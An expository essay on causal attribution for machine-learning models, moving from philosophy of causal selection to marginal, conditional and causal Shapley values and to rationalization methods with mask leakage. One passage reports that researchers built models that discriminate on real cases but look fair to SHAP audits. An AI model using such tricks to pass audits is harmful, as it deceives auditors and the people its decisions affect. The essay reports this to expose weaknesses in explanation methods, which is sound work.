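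David Lewis, who analysed causes in terms of what would have happened without them, did not try to explain how people distinguish causes from background conditions. In 1973 he called the principles they use "principles of invidious discrimination" and said that he wanted a concept of cause that made no such distinctions. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, use the name *egalitarianism* for the view that this is also the ordinary concept. On this view, the causes of an email being sent include the click on "send", the electricity, the oxygen in the room and the absence of a hungry lion.

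Egalitarianism has the advantage of separating what happened from what anyone thinks of it. For instance, a court may need to know what harm followed from a defendant's negligence before deciding whether to hold the defendant liable.

People don't seem to treat all causes equally, which is a problem for the egalitarian. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) told 18 students about a receptionist whose pens ran out after an administrative assistant and a professor each took one. Only administrative assistants were allowed to take pens. The students tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did, although the shortage depended equally on both. Many later experiments have found the same pattern.

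Bebb and Beebee describe two replies an egalitarian can give. She can say that the students' judgements are mistaken, perhaps because blame distorts them, or that the students were choosing the cause most worth mentioning and would not seriously deny that the assistant's pen mattered too. Bebb and Beebee think the usual experiments are poorly designed to test the second reply.

The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré (1959) proposed that normal conditions are background and departures from them are causes, which fits the pen case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates this with a plant that dies while its owner is on holiday. Neither of two neighbours watered it, but only one had promised to, and only that neighbour's failure sounds like a cause.

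But what is normal depends on who is asking. Scientists from Venus, where the air has no oxygen, might well name oxygen as the cause of a fire on Earth. If the department changed its rule about pens, the same two people could take the same two pens, and a different person would be the cause. Bebb and Beebee conclude that if causation is a relation in nature that holds regardless of our interests, normality cannot help decide what causes what.

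Ned Hall (2007) gave an argument on the other side, which matters for networks because it begins with a system whose equations are all known. Suzy and Billy both have a grievance against a neighbour. Billy tells Suzy that he will break the neighbour's window, so she stays at home, and he breaks it. In a second story, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, jumps aside and survives. The same equations fit both:

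| Variable | Window | Hiker |
|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | Suzy has a grievance | No other danger threatens |
| C = 1 | Billy has a grievance | The boulder falls |
| A = B and not C | Suzy throws | The path stays safe |
| D = C | Billy throws | The hiker jumps |
| E = A or D | The window breaks | The hiker survives |

The values match as well, with A at 0 and the others at 1. Yet most people say that Billy's grievance caused the window to break, and few would say that the falling boulder caused the hiker to survive. If both judgements are right, the equations and values alone do not determine what caused the outcome, and Hall concludes that the distinction between normal and abnormal states is also needed. Someone who prefers Lewis's broad concept could instead reject one of the judgements.

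Franklin-Hall wants a rule that does not depend on the explainer's interests. She holds that a good explanation has a low *cost* and provides a lot of *stability*. Its cost is how much it says, measured by the number of ways the world might be that it rules out. Its stability is how much more reliably the event would happen, under small changes to the past, if the factors in the explanation were sure to be present.

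For example, suppose we have 1,000 slightly altered histories of a forest fire that began with a dropped cigarette. The cigarette falls in 100 of them and oxygen is present in all of them, so the forest burns in 100. If we add the cigarette wherever it is missing, the forest burns in all 1,000, a gain of 900 fires. Adding oxygen causes no more fires because it was never missing. The figures would be reversed in a factory that pumps out its oxygen but constantly produces sparks, and people do name oxygen as the cause when such a factory burns.

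The account also explains why biologists attribute a mammal's sex to its chromosomes but a turtle's to the temperature of its egg. Sex depends on both genes and environment in both animals, but biologists cite the factor that could easily have been different.

Some events have several unstable causes. When an angry driver speeds along a wet road and crashes, a police officer blames the speed, a psychologist the anger and an engineer the road. Under Franklin-Hall's rule, an explanation should cite all of these causes together. She concedes that when people name just one, which one they name depends on their interests. The figures also depend on which altered histories we count. She counts histories that differ by small physical changes to the world, and takes no position on whether that set is objectively special. For a language model's input, it isn't obvious whether the nearby alternatives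 include different developer instructions or only different user questions.

### A baseline selects causes

Other philosophers make the comparison part of the question. On C. K. Waters's account, which Franklin-Hall discusses, a factor counts as the cause only if it actually varies across the population under study and its variation accounts for some of the difference in outcome. A gene may explain a fly's red eyes when the fly is compared with others raised at the same temperature, while temperature may explain them when the same fly is compared with others that have the same gene but were raised at different temperatures. Michael Strevens gets a similar result by holding some facts fixed in the question, such as asking why the eyes are red *given* the temperature.

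Christopher Hitchcock treats the comparison as part of a causal claim. For example, smoking one pack of cigarettes a day rather than none may have caused Paul's lung cancer, but smoking one pack rather than two did not.

Franklin-Hall objects that such accounts do not explain why people choose one comparison over another. They may well be incomplete as theories of ordinary explanation for that reason. This omission is less of a problem for attribution, because the analyst has to choose a baseline anyway and can report it.

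Suppose a chatbot's *system prompt*, the set of instructions its developer places before every conversation, forbids medical advice. A user asks about a drug dose, and the model refuses. It refuses exactly when the system prompt contains the ban and the question is medical. A refusal counts as 1 and an answer as 0.

| Baseline run | Credit to the system prompt | Credit to the question |
|---|---|---|
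| Same system prompt, question about cooking | 0 | 1 |
| No ban in the system prompt, same medical question | 1 | 0 |
| No ban, question about cooking | Shared | Shared |

In the first row, the ban is like the oxygen in the forest. It gets no credit because it is present in both runs, even though the model would have answered without it. In the last row, the model refuses only when both changes are made, so the analyst needs a further rule to divide the credit between them.

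Screening-off gives the same result as the first row. If every conversation in a log has the same system prompt, then

P(refusal | question, system prompt) = P(refusal | question)

whatever the prompt says. The test removes a correlate because it has no effect, but it removes a standing condition because it never varies, and the frequencies in the log look the same in both cases. Only a run with a different system prompt can distinguish them.

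The right row depends on what the reader wants to know. A user who wonders why the model answered her last question but refused this one needs the first row. A developer whose customers complain about refusals needs the second, because the system prompt is the part he can change. An attribution that omits the system prompt can correctly answer the user's question, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a complete list of what the refusal depended on.

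### Effects spread over many features

A diffuse influence, such as the warm tone of a review, shows up clearly only when many features change together. Suppose a beer review contains 200 mildly warm words. Replacing any one of them with a neutral word lowers the classifier's score by 0.002, and replacing them all lowers it by 0.4. Deleting the review's mention of a gold medal lowers the score by 0.03.

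Ranking features individually puts the medal first, although the review's tone has more than 13 times the medal's effect. The top ten features would be the medal and nine of the warm words, which together would account for 0.048 of the total 0.43.

Screening-off does no better. Applied strictly, it removes none of the 200 words, because each still makes a small difference when all the others are known. The explanation then includes nearly the whole review, which makes it of little use. If the analyst ignores differences below 0.01, much as methods that set small effects to zero do, all 200 words drop out and the explanation leaves out the tone.

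In this example one could at least add up the small effects, but often even that fails. Suppose a different classifier returns "positive" whenever a review contains at least 50 warm words. In a review with 200, replacing any one of them changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero and the sum is also zero. Keeping any 50 of the words guarantees the same output whatever happens to the other 150. A method that looks for a small sufficient subset will therefore return 50 of them, chosen only by the order in which it searched.

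Strevens's theory of explanation offers a solution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes it, the theory starts with a detailed description of the causes and removes whatever the event did not need. It can also replace a detail with a weaker statement that still guarantees the event. Removal alone leaves an arbitrary 50 warm words, but weakening leaves "the review contains at least 50 warm words", which is what the classifier responds to. Franklin-Hall similarly lets an explanation cite the temperature of a gas instead of the energies of its molecules.

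The output is then attributed to a property of the whole group of words. A two-hundred-word review has far too many subsets to test them all, so the analyst has to think of a group before testing it. An analyst who suspects that the tone affects the output could rewrite the review in flat language and keep its claims the same, although the rewrite may change other things too, as pasting an object onto a new scene does.

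Snow can also be a diffuse influence. Repainting one white pixel would rarely change a classifier's answer, so a ranking of single pixels might well give the snow almost no credit. The background experiments could detect such effects because they replaced the whole background at once.

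## Removing a feature: conditioning or intervening

To measure what a feature contributes, an analyst compares the model's output with and without it. But a trained network needs a value for every input, so the analyst has to replace the feature with something. The background experiments used scenery from other photographs. For a table or a review, analysts more often average the output over many possible replacements, and researchers disagree about which ones to use.

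### Shapley values

Most of the disagreement concerns *Shapley values*, which come from a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. In attribution, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the output and a baseline. Put the features in some order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

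φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and n is the number of features. The *value function* v(S) gives the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

For the function y = ab, with baseline (2, 2) and input (3, 5), changing a from 2 to 3 raises the output by 2 if b is still 2, and by 5 if b is already 5. The Shapley value of a is the average, 3.5, and that of b is 7.5. Changing both inputs raises the output by 3 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley rule splits this extra 3 evenly between them. In the chatbot example, the ban and the medical question caused a refusal only together, so each receives half the credit.

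Shapley values are the only scores that have all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the whole payoff. A feature that never changes v receives zero. Two features that always change v by the same amount receive equal scores. If two value functions are added, each feature's score for the sum is the sum of its scores for the two functions. These properties don't determine how to compute v for a model with some of its features missing.

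### Two ways to fill the gap

Suppose a review praises both smell and taste, and we want to explain why the taste-only classifier called it positive. We need the classifier's output when only the smell sentence is known. One option is to average the classifier's outputs on the 500 reviews that praise the smell, which gives 0.82. Another is to paste praise for the smell into all 1,000 reviews and average the outputs, which gives 0.5.

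The first option uses the *conditional* value function, which averages over the missing features given the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The second uses the *marginal* value function, which averages over the ordinary distribution of the missing features, whatever the known ones are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, whose SHAP software made Shapley values popular in machine learning, defined these values in 2017 using the conditional version. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal version, which equals it when the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version was the right quantity, and that researchers developing better estimates of the conditional version were making SHAP worse.

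Their argument builds on their distinction between an object's true features and the values that someone enters into the model. When someone enters a value by hand, the other inputs keep their ordinary joint distribution, including any dependence among themselves. So the marginal value function equals the interventional expectation:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where Y is the model's output. For this reason, many papers call the marginal version "interventional".

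Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. Let X₁ and X₂ be bits that are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. In the conditional version, learning that X₂ = 1 reveals that X₁ = 1, so X₂ adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. X₂ therefore scores 1/4, the same as X₁, even though f ignores X₂. In the marginal version, X₂ scores 0 and X₁ scores 1/2.

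This can happen even when the features are not exact copies. For the review that praises both smell and taste, the conditional version gives the smell sentence a score of 0.16 and taste 0.34. The smell score is the average of two comparisons. Knowing smell raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.82 when taste is unknown, but adds nothing when taste is known. Only the second comparison is relevant to finding the features that the classifier uses. The marginal version gives smell 0 and taste 0.5.

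Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, including one on motion-sensor data from smartphones. In each of 1,000 runs, they fitted a linear model that predicted one randomly chosen feature from three others. They compared both kinds of score with what they treated as the true answer, which was the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. The marginal scores were closer, but for a linear model that answer is itself the marginal Shapley value. The experiment therefore shows how much the two versions differ on real data, but the case for the marginal version still depends on the causal argument.

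### Inputs that never occur

The marginal version has its own serious problem, which is that it can require running the model on inputs that never occur. Filling in the table above, for example, required running f on (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a real dataset, the same procedure could pair an age of twelve with a driving licence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a table whose third column is the product of the first two. Replacing the third column alone nearly always produces a row that breaks this rule. The model was not trained on such rows, yet its outputs on them affect the scores.

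The effect can be large. Consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂),

where c is any number. (The example and its arithmetic come from no published source.) On all real data x₁ = x₂, so the second term vanishes and f agrees with the function that returns x₁. Off the data the two functions differ, since f(1, 0) = 1 + c and f(0, 1) = −c. With the same fair bits, the marginal value function at (1, 1) is 0.5 with nothing known, 1 + c/2 with X₁ known, (1 − c)/2 with X₂ known, and 1 with both known. The Shapley values are

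φ₁ = (1 + c)/2 and φ₂ = −c/2.

If c = 10, the interventional scores are 5.5 and −5, although the output is only 0.5 above its average. The conditional scores are 1/4 each, whatever c is.

No test on real data could distinguish c = 0 from c = 10, so the marginal scores depend on something that the model's accuracy does not measure. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a more general result for data on the line x₁ = x₂. Changing a function's values off the line can give it almost any marginal scores without affecting its behaviour on the data.

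Kumar and colleagues describe how Dylan Slack and others exploited this freedom by building models that discriminate illegally on real cases but not on the artificial cases that SHAP generates. An auditor who looked at the SHAP scores would have found the models fair.

Still, 5.5 and −5 accurately reflect how f behaves. If someone changes x₂ from 1 to 0 and leaves x₁ alone, the output jumps from 1 to 11. That matters if the two inputs come from separate sensors and one might fail, or if an attacker can edit one column. If the inputs can only change together, it's hard to see why it would matter.

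Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, treats extrapolation as a practical problem, caused by sparse data or by a model that behaves badly away from that data. Kumar and colleagues consider it a defect in the approach itself. Rozenfeld's description fits rare combinations, where more data would help, but not the case x₁ = x₂, where more data of the same kind would never include (1, 0).

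The conditional version avoids impossible inputs and is sometimes more useful to an auditor. If a lender's model uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, editing the race column alone doesn't change its output, so the marginal score for race is zero. The conditional score shows that race predicts the model's decisions.

But the conditional version needs an estimate of how every subset of features predicts the rest, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. Its scores also depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose A and B are independent fair bits and the model returns 1 only if both are 1. When both are 1, each gets a score of 3/8. Now add a column C, an exact copy of B. Under Kumar and colleagues' formulas, A's score rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. The model's output is the same for every real case, but adding C makes A look more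 important than B. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

### Average causal effect

Shapley values combine many sets of features. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a simpler score, the *average causal effect*, which intervenes on one feature at a time:

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline.

The first term is the average output with feature i set to α and the other inputs drawn from their ordinary distribution. The baseline is the average of that term with α drawn uniformly between the feature's lowest and highest values. Calculating this exactly takes many runs of the network, so the method approximates it from the inputs' averages and covariances and the curvature of the network's function.

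Chattopadhyay and colleagues rely on the assumption that inputs do not cause one another. Setting one input then leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so the first term is the marginal value function for a single feature. The assumption fails for networks that take their own outputs as later inputs, so for these they rerun the network after each intervention to let the later inputs change.

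To argue for the average causal effect, they return to y = ab with the baseline (2, 2) and compare the inputs (3, 5) and (3, 100). Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity along a straight line from baseline to input, gives a a score of about 3.5 for the first input and 51 for the second. They call this misleading because a is 3 both times. But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100, so the scores should differ if the goal is to explain a single output. The average causal effect instead describes what a = 3 does across typical inputs.

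An experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues shows the benefit of intervening. They trained a small recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, to classify sequences in which only the first three values determine the class. The network was 98.94% accurate. Integrated Gradients assigned some credit to all three values, but the average causal effect assigned none to the third. They then replaced each of the three values in turn with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, the second 9, and the third none.

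The network had therefore ignored a value that determined the class, and the interventional score detected this. The sizes of the scores were less reliable. The second value scored about 0.7 and the first about 0.5, even though the first had changed over 200 times as many predictions.

### When features affect one another

Marginal scores leave out the effects a feature has through other features. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues argue that this can produce poor explanations. They trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington from the date and the weather. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores explain both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December, so Heskes and colleagues think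 a good explanation should treat the two days differently.

Their *causal Shapley values* use the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

This has the same formula as the interventional expectation of Janzing and colleagues, but the intervention now takes place in the world, before anyone enters the features into the model. Setting the season to winter, for example, also makes the weather colder. A feature's score then has two parts. The *direct effect* is the change in output when the feature takes its value and the other missing features keep their distribution. The *indirect effect* is the further change caused by the feature's influence on those other features.

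*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), by Frye, Rowat and Feige, keeps the conditional value function but uses causal knowledge to limit which orders of the features it averages over, for example to those in which causes come before their effects. Features with equal contributions may then receive different scores, and the method credits a shared effect to the earliest cause. Reversing the orders would favour the most immediate cause instead.

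The beer reviews show how much the scores depend on the causal graph. The table gives scores from the taste-only classifier for a review that praises both smell and taste. Each cell lists the smell score, then the taste score. All three graphs fit the same 1,000 reviews.

| Method | Brand affects both sentences | Smell sentence affects taste sentence | Taste sentence affects smell sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
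| Marginal | 0 and 0.50 | 0 and 0.50 | 0 and 0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.16 and 0.34 | 0.16 and 0.34 | 0.16 and 0.34 |
| Asymmetric | 0.16 and 0.34 | 0.32 and 0.18 | 0 and 0.50 |
| Causal | 0 and 0.50 | 0.16 and 0.34 | 0 and 0.50 |

Suppose a reviewer who has just praised the smell is more likely to praise the taste, as in the middle column of scores. Setting the smell sentence to "favourable" then raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.82. The asymmetric method always adds smell first and gives it the whole 0.32. The causal method averages over both orders. When taste is added first, smell can't affect the output, so smell receives 0.16, the average of 0.32 and 0.

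*RelShap* (2026) reaches the same division for columns computed from other columns. If X₂ is a function of X₁, half of X₂'s marginal score moves to X₁.

When the brand affects both sentences, neither sentence comes first, so the asymmetric method uses the conditional scores and credits smell with an effect it doesn't have. The causal method gives smell zero. Heskes and colleagues point out another weakness of the asymmetric method. For example, if a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent fair bits is 1, each bit receives 1/4 when the output is 1. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first bit to the second changes nothing in the data or the model, but the asymmetric scores jump to 0 and 1/2.

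In practice the analyst rarely knows the full graph. With the software for these methods described in *shapr* (2025), the user specifies a partial order of the features. For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify whether features at the same level share a hidden cause. In the bike model, for instance, Heskes and colleagues put the long-term trend first, then the season, then all the weather variables, which they assumed affect one another.

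*Causal SHAP* (2025) instead learns the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, which looks for cases of screening-off among the features. This avoids relying on someone's opinion, but it has the same limits as any inference from frequencies to graphs. An algorithm could not tell from the reviews which column of the table applies, and the causal scores in the middle column differ from those in the other two.

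### What a feature adds of its own

In the bike model, season influences temperature, so part of temperature's effect on the prediction begins with the season. *Intrinsic causal contribution* separates what a feature adds from what it passes on from other features. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to neural networks and explains it with a relay race. If the first runner hands over the baton three seconds late and the second hands it over five seconds late, the second runner's intrinsic contribution to the delay is two seconds.

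In a structural causal model, what a feature adds of its own comes from its outside factor, Uⱼ. Saha and colleagues rewrite each feature in terms of these factors. They then measure how much of the variation in the output ŷ each factor explains beyond a set I of others:

Var(E[ŷ | U_I, Uⱼ]) − Var(E[ŷ | U_I]).

They average this either over all sets, with Shapley's weights, or only over orders in which causes come before effects.

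Suppose again that the smell sentence affects the taste sentence. Knowing the smell sentence moves the taste-only classifier's expected output from 0.5 to either 0.82 or 0.18, which explains a variance of 0.32² = 0.1024 out of the output's total variance of 0.25. If we credit causes before their effects, the smell sentence contributes 41% of the variation, even though the classifier never uses it, and whatever else affects the taste sentence contributes the other 59%. These figures describe variation across all the reviews, not the output for any single review.

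Saha and colleagues' version assumes that the features have no hidden common causes, so it would not apply if an unrecorded brand affected both sentences. It also requires learning the equations that relate the features, or at least knowing the graph.

Their main test sets the features that a method ranks as unimportant to zero and measures how much the output changes, with smaller changes counting as better. The intrinsic scores did slightly better than the best alternative on a fuel-economy dataset (a total of 0.252 against 0.272) and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending (0.517 against 0.548). On synthetic data the method tied with nearly all the others. But setting an input to zero tests whether the network uses it directly. A feature that acts only through other features could have a large intrinsic contribution and still make no difference in this test, as the smell sentence would.

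The same confusion seems to affect one of Saha and colleagues' examples. They expected a feature W to receive almost no credit because the outcome depends on it only through two other features. That reason isn't enough, because an upstream feature can contribute a lot through others, as the 41% for smell shows.

### Where the dispute stands

Much of the disagreement disappears once the questions are separate. For the smell sentence and the taste-only classifier, the questions are:

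| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | If someone edits only the smell sentence in the input, how does the output change? |
| Conditional Shapley | How much does the smell sentence reveal about the output? |
| Average causal effect | How does the average output change if someone puts the same smell sentence in every review? |
| Causal Shapley | If the reviewer had written a different smell sentence, and perhaps a different taste sentence as a result, how would the output change? |
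| Asymmetric Shapley | How much does each sentence reveal about the output beyond the sentences that came before it? |
| Intrinsic contribution | How much of the variation in outputs starts with the smell sentence? |

Rozenfeld argues that the conditional version should be dropped because it treats correlation as causation. He shows that, for two features, it averages the scores obtained by assuming that the first feature affects the second and by assuming the reverse. In the beer table, averaging the asymmetric scores for the last two graphs, (0.32, 0.18) and (0, 0.50), gives exactly the conditional scores, (0.16, 0.34). This is a good reason not to read conditional scores as effects, but it is a weaker objection when someone wants to know what a feature reveals, like the auditor who suspects that neighbourhood is a proxy for race.

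Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, start from a similar complaint but want to explain the outcome in the world. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise.

Of all patients, 15% have diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If the reading is 135 and the patient ate 60 grams of carbohydrates, the chance of diabetes is about 66%. If she ate 100 grams, the chance is below 1%, because the breakfast explains the reading. Conditional scores therefore make a large breakfast look protective, because glucose is a collider and conditioning on it creates an association between breakfast size and diabetes.

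Martin and Haufe's remedy is to intervene on the other features, which they call the context, and condition only on the feature under study. Setting the glucose value cuts its links to both of its causes, so carbohydrates score zero. That score is right for the disease, but a network that predicts diabetes from both glucose and carbohydrates should lower its prediction after a large breakfast, so zero would be the wrong score for the network's use of carbohydrates.

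Software now usually uses the marginal version to attribute a model's output. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for decision trees, use it by default. The paper also notes that available software for conditional scores gives no confidence intervals with established guarantees, and develops a method to obtain them across a whole dataset.

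The marginal version may also be easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found one variant of it clearest of all, although this variant draws every missing feature independently and so produces even more impossible inputs. Their preference suggests that people will use such scores, but not that the scores are accurate.

The causal argument supports using the marginal version to find which inputs a model uses, but the objection about impossible inputs still applies to the sizes of its scores. An analyst can reduce the problem by grouping features that always change together, such as the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and replacing them together. In the two-bit example, a group containing both bits would receive the whole 0.5, whatever c is, but the analyst could no longer tell from the score which bit the function used.

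Text is harder to group in this way, because almost any word can depend on the words around it. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) objects that SHAP tests language models on combinations of words that are unlikely to appear in their training data. The paper recommends replacing words with alternatives that keep the text natural, so the result depends on a few chosen replacements rather than an average over all possible ones.

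## Selecting the part of the input that screens off the rest

Computing Shapley values requires running a model on incomplete inputs, and most ways of filling the gaps in text produce passages nobody would write. *Rationalization* instead trains a classifier to predict only from a selected part of the text. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced the method in 2016, and researchers have since extended it to images and graphs.

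### An explainer and a predictor

Rationalization trains two networks together. The *explainer* reads the whole text and gives each token a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop). The *predictor* receives the text with zeros in place of the dropped tokens and predicts the label. The kept tokens are the *rationale*, written X_Z, where X is the text and Z is the selection. The rest of the text is written X_−Z.

An explainer with no limit could keep the whole text, so training adds a penalty on the marks m₁, …, m_l that it gives the l tokens:

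Ω = λ₁ |share of tokens kept − s| + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|.

The analyst chooses the target share s, often 10%, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The second term counts the places where the selection starts or stops, so it favours whole phrases over scattered words.

The predictor never receives the dropped tokens, so supporters of the method conclude that those tokens contribute nothing to the prediction, which they call *certification of exclusion*. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) contrasts this with methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, which explain an already trained network and may highlight features it does not use.

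Training the explainer and predictor together is difficult. Dai and Goebel describe a "chicken and egg" problem: the explainer learns which tokens are useful from the predictor, but the predictor can learn only from the tokens the explainer selects. They made small networks more accurate by training them to copy a larger network's selections as well as its predictions. However, higher accuracy does not show that the selected text is what the label depends on.

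### Why informative text may be a correlate

Most versions choose the rationale by *maximum mutual information*, or MMI. The mutual information between the label and the rationale is the amount by which the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Y; X_Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In practice, both networks minimise the predictor's *cross-entropy*, the average of −log of the probability it gives to the correct label. The lowest value this can reach is H(Y | X_Z).

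In the beer reviews, the smell label is positive half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. The smell sentence predicts the label correctly in 90% of cases and provides 0.531 bits of information about it. The taste sentence predicts it correctly in 75.6% of cases and provides 0.198 bits, while a remark about the bottle provides none. The smell sentence provides the most information, so MMI would select the right sentence if training always found the best selection.

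But training improves the selection in small steps. An explainer that starts by selecting the remark about the bottle can improve by selecting the sentence about taste or the one about smell instead. If it moves to taste, the predictor then trains on comments about taste but not on comments about smell. Switching to smell may then make the predictions worse at first, so training can get stuck on taste.

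Liu and colleagues give the example of a beer review written in a smoky bar, where the reviewer could smell only "a malty cherry whiff". The plain MMI method, trained to predict the smell label, selected only text about how the beer felt in the mouth.

MMI also provides little incentive to complete a rationale. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) use the comment "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half reveals a positive opinion, so adding the other half barely improves the score. To measure this, they took the passages that annotators had marked as evidence in beer reviews and replaced some tokens with random ones from the same review. Once more than about 60% of the tokens were original, restoring the rest improved the predictions only slowly.

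### When the selection gives away the label

The explainer reads the whole text, so it can work out the label and signal it through its choice of tokens, a problem called *mask leakage* or degeneration. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the reviewer complains that "stale cereal grains dominate" the smell, and the plain method selects a hyphen. If the explainer keeps a hyphen in negative reviews and drops it in positive ones, the predictor only has to check for a hyphen.

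Because of leakage, the guarantee that unselected text did not affect the output holds only for the predictor, not for the combined system. If "stale cereal" in the smell sentence is replaced with "fresh hops", the explainer may drop the hyphen from its selection, which changes the prediction. The smell sentence is therefore a cause of the combined system's output, even though the explainer did not select it and the predictor never saw it.

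To measure the damage, Liu and colleagues gave some explainers a code of this kind by first training them to keep the first token of positive reviews and drop it from negative ones. They then trained both networks in the usual way. They scored the selections by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected tokens that annotators had marked) and recall (the share of marked tokens that the explainer selected). With the strongest starting code, the plain method predicted 87.6% of labels correctly, but its selections had an F1 of only 8.8 out of 100.

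Leakage can also hide a feature in only some cases. In an example from *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), a café's profit depends on sales of hot chocolate on cold days and iced drinks on warm days, so the temperature matters every day. But an explainer that is rewarded for selecting fewer features can drop the temperature on warm days only, and the predictor can learn that a blank means "warm". The predictions stay accurate, but the explanations for warm days leave out the temperature.

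Ellinson and colleagues replace each dropped feature with a random value from another case, so that it no longer looks like a blank. Because they draw each value separately, the result can be an impossible combination, as with marginal Shapley values, and a predictor could in principle detect it. They found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. An earlier method, REAL-x, trains the predictor on randomly blanked inputs before training the explainer, so the explainer and predictor cannot learn together to encode the answer in the choice of features.

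In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that selection can create misleading correlations even in a clean dataset. They trained an explainer to keep a random 10% of each review, with no reward for helping the predictor and so no reason to encode the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little evidence about smell. However, the predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may simply have memorised the fragments.

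Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained an attacker to select text from each review that would make the predictor give the wrong label, and it usually succeeded against the plain method. After they trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, the attacks succeeded only about half the time, and F1 rose in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by up to 9 points. Each comparison used a single random seed, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

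### Comparing environments

Shiyu Chang and colleagues introduced *invariant rationalization* in 2020. It compares groups of data, called *environments*, to distinguish features that cause the label from those that only correlate with it. A cause should predict the label in the same way in every environment, but a correlate's usefulness may vary.

Suppose the smell and taste sentences agree in 82% of reviews on one website and 60% on another. A review that praises the taste then has a 0.756 chance of a positive smell label on the first site and a 0.58 chance on the second. A review that praises the smell has a 0.9 chance on both. The method trains one predictor on the rationale alone and another on the rationale and the environment, here the website. It penalises a selection if knowing the environment improves the prediction, so it would penalise selecting the taste sentence but not the smell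 sentence.

This works only if someone can divide the data so that the correlation changes. If the sentences agreed equally often on both sites, comparing the sites would not help. Liu and colleagues object that finding a useful division usually requires knowing the correlates in advance, and that the method can't handle correlates nobody has thought of. In the results they quote, invariant rationalization beat plain MMI on all three aspects of beer when the rationale was 10% of the text, but at 20% it did worse on smell, with an F1 of 37.5 against 43.5.

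Another approach adjusts for the hidden common cause directly, which is hard when the data do not include it, as with the brand of the beer.

### Minimum conditional dependence

In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed a criterion based on screening-off that needs neither environments nor a record of the common cause. The explainer should choose the rationale so that, once the rationale is known, the rest of the text adds as little information about the label as possible. They call this *minimum conditional dependence*.

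Their justification is a theorem about d-separation. If the label has no causal effect on anything in the text, the rationale d-separates the rest of the text from the label exactly when it includes all of the label's direct causes in the text.

A rationale that leaves out a direct cause of the label can't d-separate the rest of the input from the label. A direct cause has an arrow straight to the label, so no variable lies between them to block that path.

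For the other direction, suppose the rationale includes every direct cause, and consider a path from an unselected feature to the label. There are two cases:

- **The last arrow points into the label.** The variable just before the label is then a direct cause, so the rationale includes it. Since the path leaves this variable by an outgoing arrow, the variable is the middle of a chain or a fork, and conditioning on it blocks the path.
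- **The last arrow points out of the label.** The path must then pass through a collider that the label affects. It would be open only if the rationale contained that collider or one of its effects, but by assumption the label affects nothing in the text.

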